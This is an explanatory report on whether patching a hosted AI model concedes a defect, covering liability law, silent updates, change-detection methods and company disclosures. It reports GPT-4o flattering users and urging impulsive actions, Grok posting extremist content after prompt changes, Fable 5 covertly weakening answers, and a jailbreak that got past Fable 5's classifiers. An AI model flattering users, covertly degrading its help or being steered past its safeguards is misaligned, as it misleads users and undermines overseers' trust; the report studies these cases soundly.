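# When Patching a Deployed AI Model Amounts to Admitting a Defect

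## What counts as a patch, a defect and an admission

Companies that offer AI models as online services, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, keep changing those models after release. They make the changes on their own servers, so users get the new behaviour immediately without installing anything. A patch is any change a company makes to a deployed AI system to alter its behaviour. Some patches shorten answers or add a feature, and others stop the system from doing harm.

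If a company changes its chatbot without announcing it, a family suing over an injury would like a jury to think the company has conceded that the earlier version was faulty. The company would like the jury to draw no conclusion from the change. There is no single answer to whether the company has conceded this, because "the chatbot", "faulty" and "conceded" each cover several different things, and US and EU law classify them differently.

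### What a company can change

A message to a commercial chatbot passes through several stages. In some services, a router first picks which model will answer. The provider's software then puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that apply to every conversation, in front of the message. It may also add search results or other retrieved documents. The model generates an answer from this text using its weights, the billions of numbers set in training. A safety classifier, a smaller automated system, screens the request or the answer and blocks or reroutes some of them. The user sees only the final answer, and a change at any stage can change it.

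Most people think of changing a model as retraining its weights. OpenAI retrained GPT-4o in April 2025, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

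A few words in the system prompt can also make a model perform worse, without any retraining. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, describes a clear example. Anthropic had added an instruction telling its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep text between steps to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop for two different models. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after shipping it, and the fix required no retraining either.

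The failure of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was more serious than a three per cent difference on one test. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that in July 2025 a code change gave Grok outdated instructions for 16 hours. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The company had some interest in blaming the prompt, since an old instruction sounds easier to fix than a bad model. Still, the explanation is plausible, because the system prompt is part of the text from which the model produces every answer, so one bad line reaches every user at once.

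Classifiers and routers work differently, because they determine which model answers a user, or whether the user gets an answer at all. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in testing. Someone asking about a lab result in August 2026 could therefore get an answer from a different model than the week before, even though Fable 5 itself had not changed. Routing can also change without a discrete patch. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the safety document published with the model in August 2025, describes a router that is continuously trained on signals such as users switching models. The router failed for part of a day that month, and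 GPT-5 seemed "way dumber", in the words of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

Tools and retrieval are the remaining place where behaviour can go wrong. A later version, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and returned the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI responded by editing the prompt, as Willison also recorded, although the fault came from search. OpenAI also used a prompt to patch a fault that lay elsewhere. It changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version of the model on the Monday. A prompt fix can leave the old tendency in place, and the faulty weights were still answering questions between those two steps.

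*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) puts weight changes in the model layer, and changes to prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools and routing in the system layer. A surface layer covers differences between, say, a company's chatbot and the programming interface (API) it sells to developers. The paper defines a silent update as a change that materially affects behaviour and that the company has not publicly tied to a named version and date. An undisclosed classifier change can qualify even if the weights stay the same. The paper also points out that current governance frameworks apply mostly to the weights, so they leave out much of what companies change.

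A newer version is not necessarily better. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2025) imagines a doctor who enters identical symptoms for two patients, one before an update to a diagnostic system and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The second may not be the correct one. OpenAI meant its April update to GPT-4o as an improvement, but had to reverse it. So even before considering the law, a change to a model is weak evidence that the old version was faulty.

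### Three meanings of defect

In injury law, a defect is a property of the product that makes its maker liable for harm. The American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" of the law many US courts follow, wrote the standard definition in 1965: a seller is liable for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law school casebook, reprints both this definition and the 1998 version. Liability under the 1965 rule is strict, meaning that the seller owes compensation even after taking all possible care. The 1998 version separates manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, from design defects and inadequate warnings. A design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out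 made the product not reasonably safe. Plaintiffs are interested in patches largely because a one-line prompt change that fixes a problem looks much like a reasonable alternative design that the company could have adopted at launch.

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

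Regulators use "defect" to mean a condition that obliges a manufacturer to act whether or not anyone has sued. US vehicle law, in govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, defines the word circularly, to include "any defect in performance", so the substance is in its definition of motor vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death or injury. For medical devices, the trigger is a violation of the statute. *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines a recall as the correction or removal of a marketed device that breaks the laws the agency administers and against which it would take legal action. FDA recalls include software corrections that technicians install on site.

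A defect can also be a failure to match represented performance, the level of quality or safety that the maker has told users or regulators to expect. For medical devices, this overlaps with the regulatory meaning, because the FDA generally treats a device's failure to perform as represented as a violation. For a general-purpose chatbot, the nearest thing to a representation is usually a published test result. This is harder to hold a company to, because the company can reply that the result described one snapshot, a single fixed version of the model, on the day of the test.

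In practice, a product can be defective in one sense but not another. When Claude Code got worse, Anthropic wrote that this was not the experience "users should expect". That is close to the language of the EU test, but Anthropic was writing about the quality of code, and curt answers alone don't make a coding tool unsafe. Conversely, a chatbot whose maker honestly publishes its high rate of dangerous answers performs as represented but may still be unreasonably dangerous.

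### Three kinds of admission

The word "admission" is misleading in a US court, where even a bland release note is potential evidence against the company that published it. A plaintiff can offer a company's own statements as evidence against it, including statements by someone authorized to speak for it, as an Indiana University guide to the evidence rules explains. In 2011 the rule's drafters replaced "admissions" with "statements" because a statement can be used as evidence even if it "admitted" nothing, according to *Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents*.

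A patch is conduct, and a separate federal rule restricts its use as proof of fault. According to the drafters' note to that rule, in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), a later repair "is not in fact an admission", since a company might repair a product after pure accident or after the victim's own carelessness. The drafters borrowed from Baron Bramwell, an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that the world must have been foolish before because it has since grown wiser.

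Under federal regulation, US vehicle manufacturers must file a report with a regulator when a vehicle has a defect or doesn't comply with a standard. Because the report identifies the problem as one or the other, a manufacturer can hardly call the fix an upgrade afterwards. Medical device makers must report corrections they make to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a violation that may present one. FDA staff then help decide whether the correction was a recall, so a device maker can report it without having settled that question.

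Public concessions have no standard form. OpenAI wrote that its decision to launch the flattering GPT-4o "was the wrong call". In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for a "wrong tradeoff", in a statement that Willison quoted. The apology concerned Fable 5, which would quietly weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, as Fortune (2026) reported, and after an outcry it made the intervention visible to users. Because the apology was for a deliberate, if obscurely disclosed, choice, it does not fit neatly under any of the legal meanings of defect. An opponent could still try to use it in court.

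### The dosing example

In a hypothetical case, a provider has published that its assistant gives an unsafe dose for children's medicine in 1 of 1,000 test conversations. After launch, the provider repeats the measurement and finds a rate of 6 in 1,000, and one family reports an injury. The provider adds a line to the system prompt and a filter that screens answers before they reach the user. The rate returns to 1 in 1,000. The release note reads "improvements to health answers".

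In variant B, the rate was 1 in 1,000 all along, and no family reports an injury. The provider makes the same change with the same note, and the rate halves.

| | Dosing example | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Published rate of unsafe doses | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Measured rate before the patch | 6 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reported injury | one family | none |
| Patch | prompt line and output filter | prompt line and output filter |
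| Rate after the patch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Release note | "improvements to health answers" | "improvements to health answers" |

Over 100,000 such conversations, the patch in the main example prevents about 500 unsafe doses, and the patch in variant B prevents about 50. An outsider with only the patch and the release note could not tell the two cases apart. Most of the difference lies in the 6 in 1,000 figure, which is in the provider's internal records. If the release note does not give a version and date, both patches are silent updates, even though the provider published the note.

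Even at the published error rate of 1 in 1,000, some children would receive unsafe doses, so one reported injury does not show that the assistant was performing worse than that rate. It also does not show that the assistant's answer caused the injury.

In Variant B, the patch improved a product that already did what its maker had promised. A plaintiff in an injury case could still argue that 1 unsafe dose in 1,000 was too many for a children's medicine assistant, and that the prompt line and filter that halved the rate were available from the start.

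### Two opposed worries

If every fix counts as admitting a defect, companies will hesitate to fix things. That concern is part of the reason for the American evidence rule on later repairs, whose drafters did not want to discourage steps that make products safer. The FDA wrote that a new design "does not necessarily mean that the existing device should be recalled", in guidance meant partly to reassure firms that were nervous about making enhancements.

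If a fix never counts as admitting a defect, a company can hide a defect by calling the fix an "improvement". When the FDA published its draft guidance in 2013, RAPS, a professional society for people who work in product regulation, described firms pulling products back for supposed improvements when the true reason was a deficiency. The FDA found this hard to police partly because its regulations did not define an enhancement.

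Hosted AI probably shifts the balance between these worries. Recalling an infusion pump is expensive and visible to everyone involved. Adding a line to a system prompt costs very little, and outsiders may learn of it only by testing the model before and after. Fear of liability therefore seems less likely to stop an AI company from patching a model than from describing the patch. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of their mistakes, which is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view. But those accounts came after users had complained in public, and they dealt mainly with flattery and bad code. In the dosing example, the provider has strong reason to add the filter, since another injury would cost far more, but much less reason to put "6 in 1,000" in the release note.

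## How outsiders find out that a model has changed

Outsiders, such as the family in the dosing example or a developer who has built a product on the model, cannot see the provider's internal records. They have to go by the model's name, what the provider publishes and the answers the model gives.

### Model names

Developers who use a model through an API choose it by name. Some names refer to a single snapshot, while others are aliases that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. One alias is "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose *Change Log* (2026) lists ten releases under that name, from DeepSeek-V2-0517 in May 2024 to DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name to another model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would retire the name in July.

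A program that requested deepseek-chat throughout this period would have kept running with no change to its code. DeepSeek published a version and a date for each update, but people using a product built on deepseek-chat had no particular reason to read the change log. Those who did read it would have learned little from the word "upgrade", because DeepSeek used it both for releases that raised test scores and for V3.1-Terminus in September 2025, which addressed user complaints about answers that mixed Chinese and English.

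Even a model name with a version number can come to refer to a different model. When DeepSeek retired V4 Flash in September 2026, it temporarily sent requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" to V4.1 Flash.

Anthropic has made a firmer promise. From the Claude 4.6 generation onwards, each model name refers to one snapshot, and Anthropic says in its documentation that it will not change that snapshot's weights or configuration. The promise does not seem to cover the classifiers in front of the model, since Anthropic retrained the one for Fable 5 without changing the model. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic to keep the promise.

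OpenAI's older API comes closer to offering a check, because it returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code for the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending one prompt, with identical settings, to six OpenAI model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and four of the six were dated snapshots that developers treat as fixed. This doesn't prove that the models' behaviour changed, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers, and a new one may only mean that a different server handled the request. But outsiders can't use a code that varies this much to tell when a model's behaviour has changed, and OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated.

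Unclear version information causes trouble for regulators too. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which was meant to fix the problem.

### What companies publish

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures how much companies disclose about changes to models after release. It covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting services, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI, that run models for other developers. The scorecard has 29 questions for the model companies, worth up to 37 points, and four more for the hosts. The evidence came only from public documents, terms of service and ordinary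 API access. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not independently rescore the companies.

The nine model companies averaged 16.4 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, although Meta's API was not fully open to the public for part of the study.

| What outsiders can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
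| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Changes in how existing models behave | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Changes flagged as relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot used in safety tests | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to verify that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The third row is uncertain because the paper's text gives four companies, but the score printed beside it gives three. None of the paper's tables resolves the discrepancy.

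Most changelogs record new models and price changes. In the dosing example, a provider with a changelog would probably list the change as "improvements to health answers", and at seven of the nine companies nothing would mark the entry as related to safety. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score is not evidence of misconduct, because a company may keep careful records that it doesn't publish.

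OpenAI could reply that a published result described a different snapshot, because its system card for GPT-5 does not identify the snapshot it tested. The card gives safety scores for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic came closest to linking its safety results to a served model. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 identifies the released snapshot as the one it tested, though some of the figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions.

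The hosting company Replicate labels each deployed model with a hash, a code computed from the model's contents, so a tester can record the hash and later confirm that the same model is running. Other companies' failure to offer this is therefore mostly a choice. The solution is only partial, because a hash of the weights alone would miss a new system prompt or classifier.

Disclosure in general may be getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual rating of AI developers, gave an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the drop may come from new questions and newly rated companies in the 2025 edition.

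### Detecting a change from the answers

Outsiders can also look for changes in the model's output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers to detect changes in a model.

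1. They send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. The API returns the token and the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. They repeat the request, because the numbers fluctuate even when the model is the same. Different chips, and the other requests being processed at the same time, slightly alter the arithmetic.
3. They collect a second batch of replies at a later time and average each token's log probability within each batch. The test statistic $S$ is the average gap between the two batches:

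$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens in the replies, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s averages in the earlier and later batches.

4. They mix the two batches together, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate $S$, many times over. If the model hasn't changed, the real split should look like a random one. The share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one is the p-value, and a very small p-value makes noise an unlikely explanation.

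Suppose three tokens average −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0 in July, and −0.5, −1.1 and −4.3 in August. The gaps are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, so $S$ is 0.5. If 2 out of 1,000 random splits give an $S$ at least that large, the p-value is 0.002. That is strong evidence from a single test, but someone who ran the test every hour would get about 18 such results a year by chance.

Chauvin and colleagues used a stricter rule for live services, flagging a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They polled 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months in 2025, and compared each day's replies with the previous day's. They found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. Part of the reason is that OpenAI,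 xAI and Microsoft's Azure together accounted for only about a fifth of the endpoints. They flagged no changes in the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, hourly checks of one endpoint with log-probability tracking cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for a method that compares longer answers to 25 prompts and $332 for one that repeats 100 algebra questions. Log-probability tracking was also the most accurate of the three in tests on deliberately altered copies of open models, and it could often detect a single step of further training.

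Its main weakness is that the provider has to return the probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. A one-letter prompt can also miss a patch that affects only certain topics. In the dosing example, the new line in the system prompt would probably shift the probabilities, but a filter that blocks unsafe doses would not change the reply to "x".

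A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the reply. It sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero. Most prompts then get the same first token every time, but for some prompts two tokens are so close to a tie that the reply switches between them from one request to the next. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then picks the same one every time. The researchers proved that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become easier to detect with tied prompts and harder to detect with the rest.

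To find tied prompts, the method sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that get different replies. This turned up at least one tied prompt at 78% of 131 endpoints. Each later check needs 15 short replies, three for each of five prompts. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices cost about $2.20 a year, roughly a thirtieth as much as the best earlier text-only method but more than log-probability tracking. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the method flagged eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model twice the size. Such confirmation is rare, so most of the changes in both studies are only suspected.

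### Why the model changed

These tests can show that something changed but not why, so they can't distinguish an improvement from the repair of a defect. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor that flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed, so the cause was neither an improvement nor a correction to the model. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four other providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

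More specialised tests can narrow down the cause a little. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of cases in which one model had replaced another, and only 8% of cases in which the same model ran at a slightly different temperature. However, it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model was set to reason for more or less time. A new system prompt can also make an unchanged model look like a different one, according to *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026). An outsider could therefore mistake the prompt line in the dosing example for a new model.

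Random variation between answers can also be mistaken for a change in the model. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write the same database function on consecutive days. Its code passed every test on the first day and failed one on the second. They suspected an unannounced infrastructure change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation is at least as likely.

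Whoever can run both versions on the same requests can measure the change directly. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure, the share of requests for which the outcome differs between two versions:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ gives for request $x$, such as an answer or a refusal. A value above zero can reflect either better or worse outcomes. The measure can miss the most important change. If the dosing filter blocks unsafe answers in 5 of 1,000 conversations, $D$ is 0.005. If the new prompt line instead leads the assistant to give the correct dose in those five conversations, $D$ is zero, because the outcome is "an answer" both before and after.

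An outsider who wants to find out whether the old assistant was unsafe has to ask it about children's doses and check the answers against medical references. About 2,500 test conversations on each version would separate a rate of 6 unsafe answers in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 1,000 by about three standard errors. In variant B, where the rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the same separation would take about 54,000 conversations on each version. In both cases, the outsider has to test the old version before the provider replaces it, or hope the provider still offers it as a snapshot.

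### Restrictions on testing

Running thousands of test conversations may also break the provider's rules. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as doing so. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking, even though Cohere earned the highest percentage of the points available to it on the scorecard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using their services to compete with them.

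The figure of six probably overstates the obstacle for a university lab, which could reasonably argue that testing medical advice is not building a rival chatbot. In the one enforcement case that Abraham and Bucknall cite, Anthropic cut off API access for OpenAI, a direct competitor, in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Still, a small lab that depends on the same API for its other research may not want to risk losing access. The scorecard proposes legal protection for good-faith testing, alongside rules on which changes a company must disclose.

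Data retention can be an obstacle even where the terms allow testing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Testers have good reason to keep their questions private, because a provider that knows them could tune a new version to answer them as the old one did while it behaves differently elsewhere, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out.

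## What AI companies have said when they fixed a model

Outside tests can rarely show why a model changed, so most of what the public knows about the reasons comes from the companies. Between April 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all had to explain such changes in public. They spoke of "improvements", "bugs" and "wrong tradeoffs", and so conceded quite different things.

### OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o

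OpenAI rolled out its retrained GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The 25 April entry in the company's *Model Release Notes*, headed "Improvements to GPT-4o", lists better handling of memories and of science problems, along with "subtle changes to the way it responds".

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the company's launch process had no test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, so OpenAI launched it. VentureBeat (2025) reported that within days, users, AI experts and former executives were complaining that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones.

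OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on Tuesday 29 April, the day after it began restoring the old version. The company called the update "overly flattering or agreeable", blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in training and wrote "We fell short". Willison (2025) found this explanation "relatively thin", but he compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good outage postmortem for "an AI personality bug". The main new fact in the second explanation was that OpenAI had heard testers' doubts and decided to launch the update anyway.

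OpenAI also acknowledged that its Model Spec, the public document setting out how its models should behave, discourages flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, had made the same point to Fortune (2025) before the rollback. OpenAI therefore came close to conceding that the model was defective in the sense of not performing as represented, since it did something the company had told the public it shouldn't do. OpenAI added that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including around mental health. Families have since sued over GPT-4o, and this statement about safety is probably more useful to them than any apology for flattery.

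### Whether OpenAI announced its later updates

In its second explanation, OpenAI promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations.

OpenAI has mostly kept the first part of the promise. Before making it, in August 2024, the company announced a GPT-4o update as "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it couldn't yet say exactly how the answers differed. After the promise, it logged much smaller changes, such as a new system instruction about generating images and an update that cut teaser phrases like "You'll never believe". In August 2026, it gave ChatGPT a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol and left the old one running in Codex, its coding tool. To prevent confusion, OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two versions by their month of release.

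On 6 June 2025, five weeks after making the promise, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a snapshot of another model, o4-mini, because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in flagged content. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier, but the release notes contain no entry for that deployment.

In September 2025, ChatGPT began switching some emotional conversations to a different model partway through. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" and explained the test in a post reproduced by Willison (2025). The Decoder reported that OpenAI had described this kind of routing in an earlier blog post, but only for moments of "acute distress", and that users could see the switch only by asking ChatGPT which model was active.

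The longest delay between a change and its disclosure began in January 2026, when OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spends reasoning before it answers. By mistake, it also shortened the "Extended" setting, which users choose for harder questions. OpenAI did not disclose this until 4 February, 25 days later, when it restored the setting and explained the mistake in its release notes.

OpenAI has done worse at reporting known limitations. Its entry for a June 2025 voice update lists some, including unexpected changes in tone and pitch, but its entries for the 2026 updates to its Instant models list none.

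### xAI's Grok

Both of xAI's 2025 failures came from the instructions Grok received, so they belong to the system layer. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's salary. Users and reporters noticed quickly. Within a few hours the behaviour had stopped and many of the replies had been deleted.

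xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on 15 May it posted a statement, which VentureBeat quotes, blaming an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also said that the change had got around its code review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

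xAI had explained an incident in February the same way, as The Decoder (2025) points out. The explanation is weaker the second time. One employee who ignores the rules may be bad luck, but if people can change the prompt without permission twice in about three months, the fault lies in the company's controls.

In July xAI gave a different explanation. A few days before the "MechaHitler" posts, Musk had promoted an update that would "significantly" improve Grok. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Grok praised Hitler the same day. Engadget reported that xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July and blamed "deprecated code" for making Grok susceptible to the views in X users' posts, including extremist ones. In the longer version of the statement in iHeart's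 *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI traced the fault to code "upstream" of the bot.

xAI maintained that the language model itself was sound, but people who read Grok's posts were dealing with the whole system, and xAI chose and ran all of it. According to The Decoder, xAI also called the July failure an isolated incident, although bad instructions had caused the May failure too. Publishing the prompts might not have exposed the July fault, because other code can add text that doesn't appear in the published prompt.

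### Anthropic's Claude Code

Anthropic's coding tool got worse in the spring of 2026 because of three separate changes to the software and settings around the model. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the tool seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that Claude was slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort, and Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the tool. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, but most never changed the default. Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April and called the March change "the wrong tradeoff".

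The second change, made on 26 March, was meant to cut costs. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, the tool was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later step, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. It became forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes the bug also used up some customers' usage limits faster. The code had passed human review, automated review and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments hid the fault from Anthropic's staff, who took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

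The third change was the word limit in the system prompt, which Anthropic added on 16 April and withdrew on 20 April.

Users noticed the problems before Anthropic understood them. The company began looking into complaints in early March, but at first it could not tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback, and its tests did not reproduce the problems. On 23 April, 28 days after the second change and 7 days after the third, it published its postmortem and reset every subscriber's usage limits. Developers had complained that Anthropic made its changes quietly (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). This criticism fits the second and third changes better than the first, which Anthropic had explained from the start.

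Anthropic wrote in the postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models", but it had lowered the reasoning effort knowing that its own tests showed slightly lower intelligence. Both statements can be true if "models" means only the weights, though a programmer using Claude Code would have had no reason to read the word so narrowly.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

In the next case, Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that quietly weakened its help with cutting-edge AI development, and the patch came later. The safeguards could rewrite the user's prompt, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction or slightly adjust its weights, so they worked in both the system layer and the model layer. In the original system card, preserved by Willison (2026), Anthropic wrote that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and estimated that they would affect about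 0.03% of traffic.

The safeguard was not a silent update under Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because the card tied it to a named model on the day of release. But users could not tell when an answer had been weakened. Readers of the card found the paragraph about the safeguard within hours. Goldman reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the safeguard "secret sabotage".

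Anthropic had defended the safeguard in the card as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. Within two days it apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". In a longer explanation, which Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it had wanted to release the model quickly, and a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses. It said a hidden safeguard could target requests more narrowly, with very few false alarms.

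The patch made the restriction visible but did not remove it. Fable 5 now routes these requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, and developers using the API receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests, so some users may have ended up worse off.

Anthropic described the same change quite differently in its formal documentation. In the 11 June changelog entry of its *System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had "updated the behavior of these safeguards". The entry includes no apology and is listed alongside corrected figure labels and a switch to American spelling, so someone who reads only the changelog would take the change for routine maintenance. The revised card does keep a short passage about the first version, in a section on the model's welfare.

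### Fable 5's suspension

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government forced it off the market over a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found the jailbreak, and Amazon told the White House about it on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On Friday, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model and failed. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only selected partners can use. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that night.

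Anthropic denied from the start that there was a serious fault. In its statement that day, which Willison (2026) quotes, it called the jailbreak "narrow" and "non-universal" and said the jailbreak had turned up a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known. By 30 June, when it published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had test results to support this. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that code.

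Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that it believes are harmless, as a safety margin, so that dangerous requests are less likely to get through. In its view, the jailbreak was "a borderline case" because it had only let through requests within this margin. Anthropic had also warned at launch that probably no model can resist every jailbreak, so it could say that Fable 5 had performed as represented. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with what was in it.

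Officials saw a "national security threat". One told Axios that officials did not regard other companies' models as threats, because those models fell short of the level set by Mythos. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards added, so a flaw in the safeguards could matter to the government even if it had let through only trivial material so far. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said "this would have never happened" if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

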